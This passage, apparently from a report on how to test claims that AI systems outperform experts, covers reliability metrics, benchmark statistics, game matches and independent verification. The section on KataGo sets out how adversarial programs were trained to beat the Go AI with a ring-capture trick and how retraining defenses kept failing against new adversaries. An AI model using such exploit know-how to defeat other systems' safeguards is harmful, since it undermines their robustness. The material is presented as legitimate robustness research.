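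Testers can also use the formula to decide how to divide a fixed number of attempts. Suppose they can run 1,000 attempts, and the system's success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent across tasks. The standard error of the average is 1.6 percentage points with 1,000 tasks and one attempt at each, 2.4 points with 200 tasks and five attempts at each, and 4.3 points with 50 tasks and 20 attempts at each. New tasks are always better than repeats for estimating the average. But testers can't measure consistency from one attempt per task, so 200 tasks with five attempts each is often a sensible compromise.

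Repeating each task can help a lot if the set of tasks is already fixed. Miller's example has 198 questions, the size of GPQA Diamond. Under his assumptions, collecting ten answers to each question instead of one reduces the smallest lead the test can reliably detect from 13.2 points to 7.5. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found a larger effect on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. Two typical models had to be 11 points apart for the difference to be significant if the analysis ignored that they had answered the same problems. Comparing them problem by problem reduced this to 8 points, and also averaging many answers to each problem reduced it to between 2 and 4.

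Those figures come from comparisons between models, which tend to do badly on the same questions. A model and a human expert probably share fewer weaknesses, so giving them the same tasks will save fewer trials. Averaging repeated attempts is also harder with people because, as Wang points out, they cannot completely forget their earlier thoughts. An expert's later attempts at the same problem are revisions of the first. Testers can instead give each expert several versions of a task that differ in detail but not in difficulty.

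A claim that a system outperforms experts in a field always extends beyond the tasks tested, so its confidence interval has to account for chance in both the selection of tasks and the outcome of each attempt. More attempts at the same tasks will not correct for an unrepresentative selection. If a developer claims only that a system can solve five named open problems, the selection adds no uncertainty, because the claim covers no other tasks.

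### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. All-k reliability, often written pass^k, is the chance that every one of them does. If a system succeeds with probability p on each attempt, independently, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

all-k reliability = pᵏ

A system that is right 90 percent of the time will be right five times running only 59 percent of the time.

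An average over many tasks isn't enough to calculate all-k reliability. Suppose one system always solves half of the tasks and never solves the other half, while a second has a 50 percent chance on every attempt at every task. Both average 50 percent. Over five attempts, the first system's all-five reliability and pass@5 are both 50 percent, while the second has an all-five reliability of 3 percent and a pass@5 of 97 percent.

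Real systems fall between these extremes. According to *Beyond pass@1* (2026), OpenAI's older GPT-4o model succeeded on 61 percent of single attempts at the retail tasks in τ-bench, a customer-service test, but succeeded on all eight attempts for only 25 percent of the tasks. If every task had been equally hard, that second figure would have been only 2 percent, so there must have been many tasks that the model almost always got right. *SWE Atlas* (2026) reports that coding agents' scores fell by a factor of two to three when they had to solve a task in all three attempts rather than in at least one.

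Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) provide the most detailed recent data in *One Success Isn't Reliability*. They gave each model 20 attempts at each of 507 business tasks, such as changing a hotel booking or updating an insurance claim, and checked whether the company's records ended up correct.

| Model | Average | Solved at least once in 20 | All-20 reliability | Tasks always solved | Tasks never solved |
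|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 79.1% | 47.5% | 241 | 106 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 71.0% | 46.9% | 231 | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 93.9% | 17.6% | 68 | 31 |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have almost the same average, but Astra either succeeded every time or failed every time on three-quarters of the tasks, while Kimi did so on only a fifth. An employer could learn which jobs not to give Astra and trust it with much of the rest. Somebody would have to check nearly everything Kimi did, although a good enough check could in principle bring its success rate close to 94 percent.

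The all-20 figures are slightly too high. Li and colleagues raise each task's observed success rate to the 20th power, so a task that a model solved 19 times out of 20 still counts as 0.36 of a success. If only tasks solved in all 20 attempts count, Astra's reliability is 45.6 percent and Kimi's is 13.4 percent. The unbiased estimate of all-k reliability is the number of ways to choose k of the successes divided by the number of ways to choose k of the attempts. For eight successes in ten attempts, this gives an all-five reliability of 56/252, or 22 percent, whereas raising the success rate to the fifth power (0.8⁵) gives 33 percent.

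In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 five times on each task in two benchmarks. Accuracy rose substantially over that period, but reliability improved only a little. Results varied between runs even with the models' adjustable randomness set to zero, and many models did worse on reworded instructions that meant the same thing. Repeated trials should therefore vary the wording, or they will overstate how consistent a system is in use. Cui and Alexander (2026), in *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, also found considerable variation when six models repeated the same data analysis with the same settings.

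Rabanser and colleagues sampled only models that came before GPT-6 Astra, and results on the business tasks suggest that the newest models may be more consistent. For example, in one category of *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests multi-stage data analysis, Astra either succeeded on all three attempts at a task or failed on all three. But a system that always fails is also perfectly consistent, so consistency is useful only if the average score is also high.

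### The AA-AnalystAgent results

Some testers now use all-k reliability as their main score. AA-AnalystAgent, a benchmark from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, has 80 questions about real spreadsheets and documents. One task, according to IBTimes UK, is to work out from expenditure reports what California's Medicaid program spent on medical transport. Each model attempts every question five times, and a question counts as solved only if all five answers are correct. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-AnalystAgent* (2026) argues that an answer which is right only some of the time still needs checking, which is the work the agent was supposed to remove. On BioMysteryBench, which the section on biology covers, models solved some problems in at least one of five attempts but not in all five.

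At the launch in August 2026, Claude Opus 5 solved 54 percent of the questions in all five trials, the highest share of any model. GPT-5.5 had a slightly higher average (66 percent against 64) but solved only 50 percent every time. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview solved 81 percent at least once and 41 percent every time, and finished ninth.

By early December, GPT-6.2 Astra led on all-five reliability, answering 62.5 percent of questions correctly in all five trials, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-AnalystAgent Benchmark*. Inkling 2 Small had the highest average, 71.3 percent, and Inkling 2 Mini solved the most questions at least once, 91.3 percent. Because Astra's average was no higher than 71.3 percent, at least seven-eighths of its correct answers came from questions it got right every time. If it had been equally likely to succeed on every question, an average of 71.3 percent would have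 given it an all-five reliability of only 18 percent.

Astra solved 50 of the 80 questions, or 62.5 percent, on all five attempts. That consistency is impressive, but it is weak evidence about how Astra compares with human experts, because the confidence interval runs from about 51 to 73 percent and the leaderboard compares models only with each other. A good analyst who did five versions of each task would make mistakes too, and nobody can say whether Astra's score is better or worse than an analyst's until some analysts have tried.

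A claim to outperform experts should specify the number of attempts, k, as well as the margin. The right number depends on how many times people will rely on the system before someone checks its work. Five is a reasonable default for k, and testers should also report the average score. A system that has a higher average than the experts but is less consistent may be the worse choice for unsupervised work.

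### When the best of several attempts should count

Pass@k is a fair measure for some claims. If a system writes a hundred attempted proofs in the formal language Lean, and Lean accepts one, the theorem is proved and the other 99 only used computing time. Human mathematicians also discard many failed ideas before they publish. The same reasoning applies to finding a flaw in a program, where running the attack shows whether it works. In these cases, the checker is part of the system under test, and the cost of running the system includes all the failed attempts. The experts should be able to use the same checker and try as often as their time allows.

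The check has to be very dependable. Suppose a system is right on 10 percent of its attempts. Twenty attempts will then produce at least one correct answer 88 percent of the time. If the checker accepts every correct answer but also 5 percent of the wrong ones, then in 1,000 attempts it will accept, on average, 100 correct answers and 45 wrong ones, so about 31 percent of the accepted answers will be wrong.

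Most professional work has no such check. Li and colleagues examined nearly 80,000 failed attempts at their business tasks. In 81 percent of them, the agent had changed the records and ended the conversation normally, so a customer would probably have thought the job was done. Only a comparison with the correct final records exposed these failures. Testers who use an answer key to pick the best of 20 attempts at such a task are giving the system help that no user would have.

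Pass@k is also misleading when a failed attempt does harm. A surgeon cannot operate 20 times and keep the best result, and a wrong refund may be hard to recover. For such tasks, testers should score the first attempt and examine the worst attempts separately.

### Rare and serious errors

A system that writes 300 prescriptions without a dangerous mistake could still make one in the future. If its true rate of dangerous mistakes were 1 percent, it would get through 300 prescriptions safely about 5 percent of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049), so a rate of about 1 percent remains plausible. In general, after n trials with no failures, the 95 percent upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. The usual formula for the standard error gives zero in this situation, and Milletarì and Kundu warn against reading that as certainty.

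If the best doctors make one such mistake in 1,000 prescriptions, it takes about 3,000 trials without a failure to show that the system is at least as safe. A single failure raises the requirement to about 4,700 trials. Ordinary testing is impractical for very rare disasters. Rabanser and colleagues cite a US aviation target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, which would take three billion hours of failure-free flying to confirm.

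Testers need far fewer trials if they sample only the cases where serious errors are possible. Suppose 2 percent of prescriptions involve a dangerous combination of drugs, and testers draw 300 of those. If the system makes no errors on them, the upper limit on its failure rate would be 1 percent of the dangerous cases, or 0.02 percent of all prescriptions. A random sample would need 15,000 prescriptions to establish the same limit. The method works only if the testers know which cases are dangerous, and a new kind of system may make mistakes in cases that no doctor would have thought risky.

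Graders also have to notice the errors. If a grader misses half of the serious mistakes, finding none in 300 trials still leaves a true rate of about 2 percent plausible. The estimate needs the same adjustment when the grader is an AI. *A Calibrated Instrument* cites work by Feng and colleagues on how to correct for an imperfect AI judge when certifying that a failure rate is below a tolerable level.

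Serious errors should be assessed separately from the average score. A system that does better work than experts 99 percent of the time and causes a disaster in the other 1 percent could still have an excellent average. For this reason, Rabanser and colleagues treat safety as a separate requirement and leave it out of their overall reliability score. Anyone claiming that a system outperforms experts should likewise set a maximum rate for each kind of serious error, preferably the experts' own rate.

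### Reporting the best of many results

The top scorer among 20 equally good versions of an AI system will have been lucky, just like the top scorer among 20 equally good experts. Suppose a developer tries 20 combinations of prompt, harness and reasoning setting on a 100-task test, and each would solve 80 percent of such tasks in the long run. The best of them will score about 87 percent by luck. If the developer publishes only that score, the system will seem to beat an expert whose true rate is 83 percent. Retesting the winner on fresh tasks corrects for this, as it does with the experts.

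Comparing many models creates a similar problem. The AA-AnalystAgent leaderboard launched with 26 models, which makes 325 possible pairs. If all the models were equally good, about 16 pairs would still differ significantly at the 5 percent level. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, corrects for every pair, not just those someone chooses to report. One of its methods, Holm's procedure, sorts the comparisons by p-value, which is the chance of a difference at least that large if the two models were equal. With 325 comparisons, the smallest p-value has to be below 0.05/325, the next below 0.05/324, and so on until one fails. An evaluator who tests ten systems against the best experts and announces only the winner needs this kind of correction.

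Testers can also mislead themselves by deciding when to stop based on the results so far. If they check the results at five evenly spaced points during a test and stop as soon as the system is significantly ahead or behind, the chance of finding a difference where none exists rises from 5 percent to about 14 percent. Deciding afterwards which runs to exclude has a similar effect. If a server crashes during some runs, for example, testers might discard only the ones the system was losing. Li and colleagues count every technical failure as a failed attempt. Repeating all crashed runs would be equally defensible if the testers choose the rule beforehand and apply it to everyone.

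The best protection is to publish the analysis plan before the first run. The plan should state the terms of the claim, the number of tasks and attempts, the main score, how the testers will treat crashed runs, when they will stop, and how they will correct for multiple comparisons. They can still explore the data afterwards, but they should label any findings as exploratory and test them again on new tasks. *A Calibrated Instrument* adds a useful check, which is to compare two samples from the same model first. If the method finds a difference between them, the testers should fix it before using it to compare a model with human experts.

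## Showing that a lead lasts

A test shows which side was ahead at the time. Sustained superiority also requires that the lead be replicated, cover a stated share of the domain, and last for a stated period while people try to overturn it. Games have the longest record of machines beating human champions. Chess programs took years to establish a lasting lead, and in Go, people found a way to beat the best programs long after most players thought the machines' lead was permanent.

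### What a famous match proves

In May 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world champion, by 3½ points to 2½. It won two games, lost one and drew three. If the two had been equally strong, Deep Blue would have won at least two of three decisive games half of the time. AlphaGo, a Go program from DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in 2016. An equal player would win at least four games out of five with probability (5 + 1)/32, or about 19 percent.

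| Match | Machine's wins and losses | Chance that an equal player does at least as well |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue and Kasparov, chess, 1997 | 2–1 | 50% |
| Deep Fritz and Vladimir Kramnik, chess, 2006 | 2–0 | 25% |
| AlphaGo and Lee Sedol, Go, 2016 | 4–1 | 19% |
| AlphaGo Master and professionals online, Go, 2016–17 | 60–0 | About 1 in a billion billion |
| AlphaGo and Ke Jie, Go, 2017 | 3–0 | 12.5% |

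The 60 online wins are much stronger evidence than the other results. AlphaGo Master, an improved version of AlphaGo, won them against leading professionals around New Year 2017. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* instead dates superhuman Go to AlphaGo's match in May 2017. That match is much weaker evidence by itself, but it gave the human hours to think, whereas the online games were fast, which favors a machine.

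The Elo system, which chess players use for their ratings, turns results like these into a measure of how large a lead is. A win counts as one point and a draw as half. If a player's rating is d points above the opponent's, the player's expected score per game is:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A lead of 400 points therefore means odds of ten to one, or an expected score of 91 percent, as *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess* explains. The same formula can convert an expected score into a lead. An expected score of 98.8 percent corresponds to a lead of 400 × log₁₀(0.988/0.012), or about 766 points. A player with that lead would win 60 games in a row a little under half of the time, so 766 points is a reasonable guess at AlphaGo Master's lead over its opponents. However, a 5 percent loss rate is still plausible after 60 straight wins and would mean a lead of only about 510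 points, while the streak sets no upper limit on the lead.

Today's chess programs get their ratings from playing each other. The Stockfish project, which develops the leading chess engine, reports that version 18 is up to 46 rating points stronger than version 17, which means an expected score of about 57 percent against it. Adding up many such steps gives an estimate of how much stronger the newest engine is than the best human, although the two never play.

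The estimate depends on the formula fitting real results, which it hasn't always done. *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations* (2025) cites an analysis of 53,305 tournaments whose results differed from the official tables. To bring results and tables into line, the international chess federation raised ratings below 2000 in March 2024 and left higher ones unchanged. The estimate also assumes that if one player beats a second and the second beats a third, the first will beat the third, an assumption that failed badly in Go.

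### Chess after Deep Blue

Kasparov had beaten an earlier version of Deep Blue 4–2 in 1996. He had no chance to study the 1997 version's games before the match, and IBM retired it without a rematch. People could still beat other programs. At a tournament in The Hague in 1997, 50 programs scored 151½ points against 148½ for 50 people, and the top human won all six of his games.

For several years, well-prepared champions could play programs on equal terms. In 2002 Kramnik, then world champion, drew 4–4 with the program Deep Fritz. He won two of the games by playing for long-term advantages that were too far ahead for the program to calculate. Kasparov drew two matches with programs in 2003. In 2006 Deep Fritz, running on a computer that anyone could buy, beat Kramnik without losing a game. That was the last major match between a person and a machine. Engines have improved ever since, and the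 Stockfish project describes its engine as stronger than any human even on old or cheap hardware.

People remained useful as partners for longer. Kasparov promoted a form of chess in which both players consult an engine, and in 2005 two amateurs skilled with chess software won an online tournament of this kind ahead of grandmasters. But in a similar tournament in 2017, an engine playing alone came first and the best human-machine team came third. Kasparov said that year that a team with the right operator could still beat the top machines.

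Later results give him little support. Players in correspondence chess may use engines and have days to think about each move. In *ELO rating*, a discussion on the chess site Lichess, one contributor counts 126 draws and no decisive games in the world championship that began in 2022. If human judgment still added much, the players with the best judgment should sometimes win. It is also possible that two nearly perfect players will draw whoever is helping them. In either case, an engine's owner would gain almost nothing from a grandmaster's help.

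The last serious human challenge came nine years after Deep Blue's victory, and engines took roughly another ten years to reach the level that Yudkowsky calls efficient. In 1997 it would have been too early to announce that machines outperformed the best humans at chess, and a claim that human experts had nothing left to add would have stayed wrong for about two decades.

### The trick that beats KataGo

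KataGo, a free Go program first released in 2019, is much stronger in ordinary play than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a second program, an adversary, solely to beat it. The adversary practiced against a fixed copy of KataGo and could look up how KataGo's neural network would respond in any position. Training the adversary took about 14 percent of the computing used to train KataGo.

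KataGo's strength depends on how many positions it examines before each move, called visits. At 4,096 visits, where Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo plays well above the level of the best humans, the adversary won 97.3 percent of 1,000 games. At 10 million visits, which takes more than an hour a move on a good home computer, the adversary still won 72 percent of 50 games.

The adversary wins by getting KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounding and capturing it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 percent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. Such rings are very rare in normal play, so KataGo's training included few of them, and a test of ordinary games would hardly ever include one.

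Apart from this trick, the adversary plays badly, and a novice on the research team beat it convincingly. *Human games* acknowledges one flaw in this test, since the adversary was planning for an opponent who played like KataGo. Even so, the results do not fit a single rating scale. By the Elo formula, a score of 97.3 percent puts the adversary about 620 points above KataGo, yet it loses to amateurs whom KataGo would easily beat.

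People can use the trick without a computer. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned it from records of the adversary's games and then won more than 90 percent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program online. He won even after giving the program a nine-stone head start, which would let a human professional beat practically anyone. Other players have since used the trick against KataGo and four other strong Go programs.

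KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its practice games from positions with rings. The original adversary soon lost almost every game, but after further training it won 47 percent of games against a May 2023 version of KataGo at 4,096 visits. Tseng, McLean and colleagues then tested this defense and two others against newly trained adversaries in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024).

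| Defense | Adversary's win rate | Visits per move by the defender |
|---|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions, December 2023 version | 65% | 4,096 |
| The same version, against a new trick without rings | 91% | 512 |
| Practice on ring positions, May 2024 version | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | 81% | 512 |
| The same system, against another adversary | 42% | 65,536 |
| A different kind of neural network, a vision transformer | 78% | 65,536 |

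The defenses made attacks harder, but none held against every new attack. According to *Beyond the Board*, the adversary that beat the December 2023 version 65 percent of the time won only 27 percent of games when KataGo searched 16 times as many positions. The adversary that won 81 percent of games after the nine rounds of retraining won 4 percent at 4,096 visits, though it had used less than 5 percent of the computing that went into the system it beat.

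*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a later design that combines the older kind of network with a transformer. The design cut the estimated chance of a successful attack from 70 to 24 percent, based on 24 recorded games by the original adversary. Ju and colleagues did not train a new adversary against their network, which is the test that the earlier defenses failed.

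### Superhuman on average or in the worst case

*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a post written before Tseng and colleagues' experiments, reaches the stricter conclusion that Go programs are probably not better than the best humans, because strong human players can beat the strongest programs with a method that other people can learn. This fits Yudkowsky's ladder, on which a superhuman system always wins.

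Adam Gleave, who worked on both sets of experiments, told Scientific American in *Can AI Be Superhuman?* that his team had started saying "typically superhuman" instead of just "superhuman". Wu said that strong Go programs are superhuman on average but not in the worst cases.

One can reasonably object that using the adversary's win rate to compare KataGo with people is unfair to KataGo. Nobody can make a fixed copy of a human champion and practice against it day and night, and such practice might expose hidden weaknesses in human champions too. A champion who lost to a strange trick would also play differently the next day. The objection is a weaker defense of KataGo's later record, because people can easily explain to a novice how to avoid the trick, while KataGo practiced on ring positions for more than a year and still lost to variants. The post had left open whether KataGo had one or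 two bugs or an endless supply. The 2024 results make it much less likely that there are only one or two, though they don't prove that the supply is endless.

A program's average win rate also depends on its opponents. Suppose a program wins 99 percent of ordinary games and 10 percent of games against people who know its weakness. If one opponent in a hundred knows it, the program wins 98 percent overall. If half of them know it, the program wins about 55 percent. Publishing a weakness can therefore lower the average without any change to the program.

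Anyone who claims that a system is superior should specify whether they mean on average or in the worst case. The worst case matters most when somebody can choose the situation the system faces, as in detecting fraud, defending a computer network or negotiating a contract. It matters less in reading medical scans, because tumors don't adapt to the software that detects them. The evidence supports the claim that KataGo outperforms the best humans in ordinary play, but contradicts extending that claim to opponents who have prepared for it.

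### Smaller versions of a game

Restrictions on a contest also limit what a victory shows. In December 2018 DeepMind's AlphaStar won ten games out of ten against two professional players of StarCraft II, a video game in which players build and command armies. A player no better than its opponents would win all ten about one time in a thousand, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But all ten games used the same map and only one of the six possible pairings of the game's three races. AlphaStar could also see every visible part of the map at once, while a human has to move a camera. A month later one of the professionals beat a new version that had to move the camera too. The new version had trained for less time, so the camera may not explain the whole difference.

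In 2019 DeepMind tested AlphaStar with all three races, a camera view like a human player's, and limits on how fast it could act. It ranked above 99.8 percent of players on the game's official server. The test was much broader, but AlphaStar placed lower in it. On a server with 100,000 players, 200 would still have ranked above it.

In April 2019, OpenAI Five beat the reigning world champions 2–0 at Dota 2, a video game for two teams of five. Both sides had to choose from 17 of the game's more than 100 characters. OpenAI then let the public play against the system for a few days under similar restrictions, and OpenAI Five won 99.4 percent of more than 7,000 games. Its 42 losses came from 29 teams, so at least one team beat it more than once. A longer trial would have shown whether other teams could learn to do the same.

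In each case, the result supports a claim only about the version of the game that the machine played. The other maps, races and characters keep their weight in the coverage formula and count as not yet shown. Similarly, if a company tests a legal AI system only on contracts under one country's law, the results support claims only about such contracts.

### What the period has to include

KataGo was available to everyone for about three years before Wang and colleagues published a strange way to beat it. Many professionals used it for training throughout that time, but they had little reason to look for such methods. The passage of time alone is therefore weak evidence of a lasting lead. A lead should count as sustained only if capable people with access to the system and something to gain have been trying to overturn it.

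A motivated rival can do better than expected against an AI system even without a trick. In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, played three games against KataGo with a two-stone head start, worth about 18 points according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match*. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that some analysts had thought a top professional might need six stones, but Shin studied KataGo for months and won 2–1. He had put his chance of winning at about 10 percent, according to Chosun Online's *AIに勝った「人間の囲碁」* (2026). If he meant his chance in each game, his chance of winning at least two of the three would have been less than 3 percent, so he had probably underestimated himself.

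The result doesn't cast doubt on KataGo's superiority in even games. Shin said before the match that beating AI on even terms was currently impossible, according to International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1*. Afterwards, he was not confident that he could keep winning with two stones. Three games are also as weak a sample as Deep Blue's three decisive games. But the match suggests that KataGo's lead over a well-prepared champion is smaller than many experts believed, which more games against unprepared champions would not have shown.

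Outside games, the period also has to include fresh tasks, because a lawyer or programmer can be tested many times on the same files, whereas two Go players soon reach a position neither has seen before. Researchers in protein structure prediction handle this with repeated blind rounds, which the section on biology describes. Each round should also retest the human experts, because they improve. One professional commentator told The Korea Times that without ten years of training with AI, human Go players would have struggled even with a three-stone handicap.

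Testing over a year, with at least three rounds of fresh tasks, is a reasonable default for most professions. It gives experts time to study the system, try out a plan and improve it. The one-year figure is a convention, and fields where a single piece of work takes years need longer. Testers should publish the system's answers after each round, give challengers free access and pay anyone who finds a repeatable way to beat it. They should report those results separately from the average on ordinary tasks, because challengers who look for weaknesses will find failures more often than ordinary tasks would reveal them.

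### One model or a line of models

Few AI models now stay current for a year. Between Epoch AI's October and November tests, Anthropic replaced Claude Fable 5.1 with 5.2 and OpenAI moved from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra. If a claim of sustained superiority is about one fixed model, that model will usually be obsolete before anyone can establish the claim. The claim could instead cover a line of models, but it would then credit each new version with results from earlier ones.

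Stockfish's developers play each new version of the chess engine against the old one, so users have direct evidence that it is at least as strong and can credit it with the old version's record. A new general-purpose model can be better overall but worse at particular tasks. For example, the version of o3 that OpenAI released scored well below its preview on the ARC-AGI puzzles. Weaknesses can also change between versions. Wang and colleagues found that an attack that worked on one version of KataGo could fail on another, and concluded that different versions have their own vulnerabilities.

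A claim about a line of models is still worth making, because employers usually buy access to whatever model is current. Before the claim is extended to a new version, that version should pass a shorter test on fresh tasks in every task family that counts towards coverage. If the claim includes the worst case, challengers also need time with the new version. A claim about a fixed model should apply only to the dates on which testers measured it.

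Those shorter tests must still be large enough to be reliable. If each test has an 80 percent chance of confirming a real lead, a line that stays ahead all year and has six releases would pass all six tests only 26 percent of the time. A failure to confirm the lead should therefore suspend the claim for that version and prompt a larger test, but not end the claim for the whole line.

### When to withdraw the claim

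Whoever makes the claim should announce at the start what would lead them to withdraw it, for the same reason that they announce the margin. The most obvious condition is that coverage falls below the promised share, either in the larger test or in the combined results of recent rounds. This applies whether the system got worse or the experts got better. Chosun Online reports an estimate that the AlphaGo of 2016 would need a three-stone handicap to play today's KataGo evenly. Shin needed only two. Both comparisons are rough, but he may now be stronger than the program that beat Lee Sedol, so the claim that the 2016 AlphaGo outperforms the best humans may have stopped being true without anyone noticing.

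If contamination or a serious grading error is found, the testers should suspend the claim at once, because the original results may never have supported it. They can reinstate it if the system still leads on clean tasks.

If an outsider reproduces a method of beating the system, the developer has to give up the worst-case claim immediately, but can keep the average-case claim as long as few users or opponents exploit the weakness. After patching the system, the developer should restore the worst-case claim only once new challengers have attacked the patched version and failed. Under this rule, KataGo would have lost its worst-case claim in 2022, and the defenses that Tseng and colleagues tested would not have restored it.

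## Independent checking and the decision to declare

A fixed margin, fresh tasks and repeated trials protect readers only if the testers used them, and readers can't tell from a published score whether they did. Someone without a stake in the result has to check, and the value of the check depends on what that person could see and control.

### Five degrees of checking

| Degree | What it can rule out | What it leaves open | Access that outsiders need |
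|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The developer's own report | Very little | Selective reporting, generous grading, contamination | None |
| 2. Published outputs | Grading errors in the work shown | Unpublished failures, contamination, hidden human help | The outputs and the grading rules |
| 3. An outsider reruns the test | Misreported scores, or scores from a version nobody can use | Contamination, a slanted choice of tasks | The model, harness, settings and tasks |
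| 4. An outsider designs and runs a sealed test | A slanted choice of tasks by the developer, most contamination | The outsider's own mistakes and interests | The model, and freedom to publish any result |
| 5. A second group repeats the finding with its own tasks | Mistakes peculiar to the first group | Mistakes that both groups share | The same access for both groups |

The second degree can be enough for a single feat, such as a published proof that anyone can check in Lean. A claim to outperform experts across a field needs at least the fourth degree, because such a claim depends on how often the system fails.

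A developer's report can be unreliable even when nobody intends to mislead. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra. On the afternoon of September 3, the post gave Astra's hallucination rate, or how often it makes things up, as 4.2 percent. By early evening the figure was 2 percent, and by the next day it was 4.2 again. OpenAI also changed the reported score of a competitor, Anthropic's Fable 5.1, on one mathematics test from 87.8 percent to 78 and then to 83. OpenAI replied that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points from run to run, and that it had made fixes so that the post gave its best estimates. Some of the changes helped Anthropic, whose models gained between 1 and 2 points on a healthcare test, so the episode isn't proof of manipulation. But readers could not tell which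 figures were right. Two Stanford researchers told Forlini that Astra's system card, the technical report that accompanies a model, omitted the number of questions in the hallucination test.

Developers also choose which tests to mention. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* reports that the launch materials left out GDPval, OpenAI's own test of professional work, although OpenAI defines AGI by performance at economically valuable work.

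An outsider's sealed test can still contain errors. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, an update in June 2026 addressed errors in 42 percent of FrontierMath's problems, 19 months after Epoch AI announced the benchmark. A second group writing its own problems would probably make different mistakes, so a lead on both tests would be more credible.

Developers can influence outside reports by deciding who gets early access and how much. Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, tested Astra before its release and judged it a fully capable AI engineer. The newsletter was doing similar work with competing models, but said it wrote about Astra because OpenAI had given it the most generous trial limits. Developers should guarantee in writing that evaluators whose verdicts support a declaration will keep their access for the whole evaluation period, whatever they find.

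### What the testers have to publish

The best available template for a full report is STREAM, a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological dangers. McCaslin and colleagues drew it up with advice from 23 experts in government, universities, civil society and AI companies. Its 28 criteria fall into six groups, which cover the purpose of the test, how it was built and graded, how developers tried to get the model's best performance, the model's results, the human or other baseline, and the interpretation. A reader scores the report 1, 0.5 or 0 on each criterion. All the information has to be in one document, so a developer that leaves out the human baseline gets no credit for one reported in the benchmark's original paper.

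For full marks, developers must also state which scores would "rule in" or "rule out" the capability, and whether they chose those scores before the test. In one invented example, a score below 60 percent on a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting is strong evidence that a model lacks expert-level skill. A higher score is only minor evidence that it has the skill, because answering such questions is easier than helping with real laboratory work. If publishing a detail would be dangerous, the developer can show it to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and publish that body's statement instead.

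STREAM grades only the reporting, so a bad test with a thorough description can get full marks. A high mark means that outsiders have enough information to find the faults. For a claim to outperform experts, the testers should add some items that STREAM does not list separately, and should publish at least:

- every problem attempted, including those the developer gave up on
- all runs on each problem, with a reason for excluding any
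- the full prompts, the harness and the reasoning setting
- the cost of all runs, including the failed ones
- any human help, from choosing the problem to editing the answer
- the human experts' results in the same detail
- a dated note of any later change to a score

Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, told Forlini he would like the last kind of note to become an industry norm.

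*FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, is an example of how to report every problem attempted. Bloom chose 68 open problems from 652 on a website about the mathematician Paul Erdős's questions. Five AI systems worked on all 68 without help, with a budget of $300 a problem, and Lean checked the answers. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and its score of 3 percent also counts the 66 it failed to solve.

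### The funding of FrontierMath

When Epoch AI announced FrontierMath in November 2024, it looked like a test of the fourth degree. More than 60 mathematicians had helped write the problems and had agreed to keep them confidential. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that OpenAI announced on December 20 that o3 had scored 25.2 percent, against 2 percent for the best earlier model. In a new version of its paper released the same day, Epoch AI thanked OpenAI for its support. *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that earlier versions had not mentioned OpenAI and that many of the mathematicians had not known about the funding.

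Epoch AI then said in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems and had access to the problems and solutions. Epoch AI was still finalizing a set of 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not see. It had also needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement. Replying to the LessWrong post, Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI said that the secrecy had been a mistake and that Epoch AI should have negotiated harder. He also said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train models on the problems.

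Some commenters wanted that agreement in writing. Others made the stronger objection that a developer can benefit from a test without training on it, by trying many versions of a model and keeping the changes that raise the score. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, believed OpenAI's score was legitimate but said Epoch AI could not vouch for it until it had tested o3 on unseen problems. The 25.2 percent was therefore OpenAI's own report, although many readers would have taken it for the result of a sealed test.

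Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about funding and access before they take part, and it now discloses OpenAI's role on FrontierMath's page. It also runs the test itself and compares scores on the problems whose solutions OpenAI has with scores on those whose solutions Epoch AI withholds. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that OpenAI had the solutions to 237 of the 290 problems in the lower tiers, and that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52 percent of those and 42 percent of the rest. On the hardest tier, it solved 55 percent of the problems whose solutions were withheld and 25 percent of the others. Neither difference was statistically significant.

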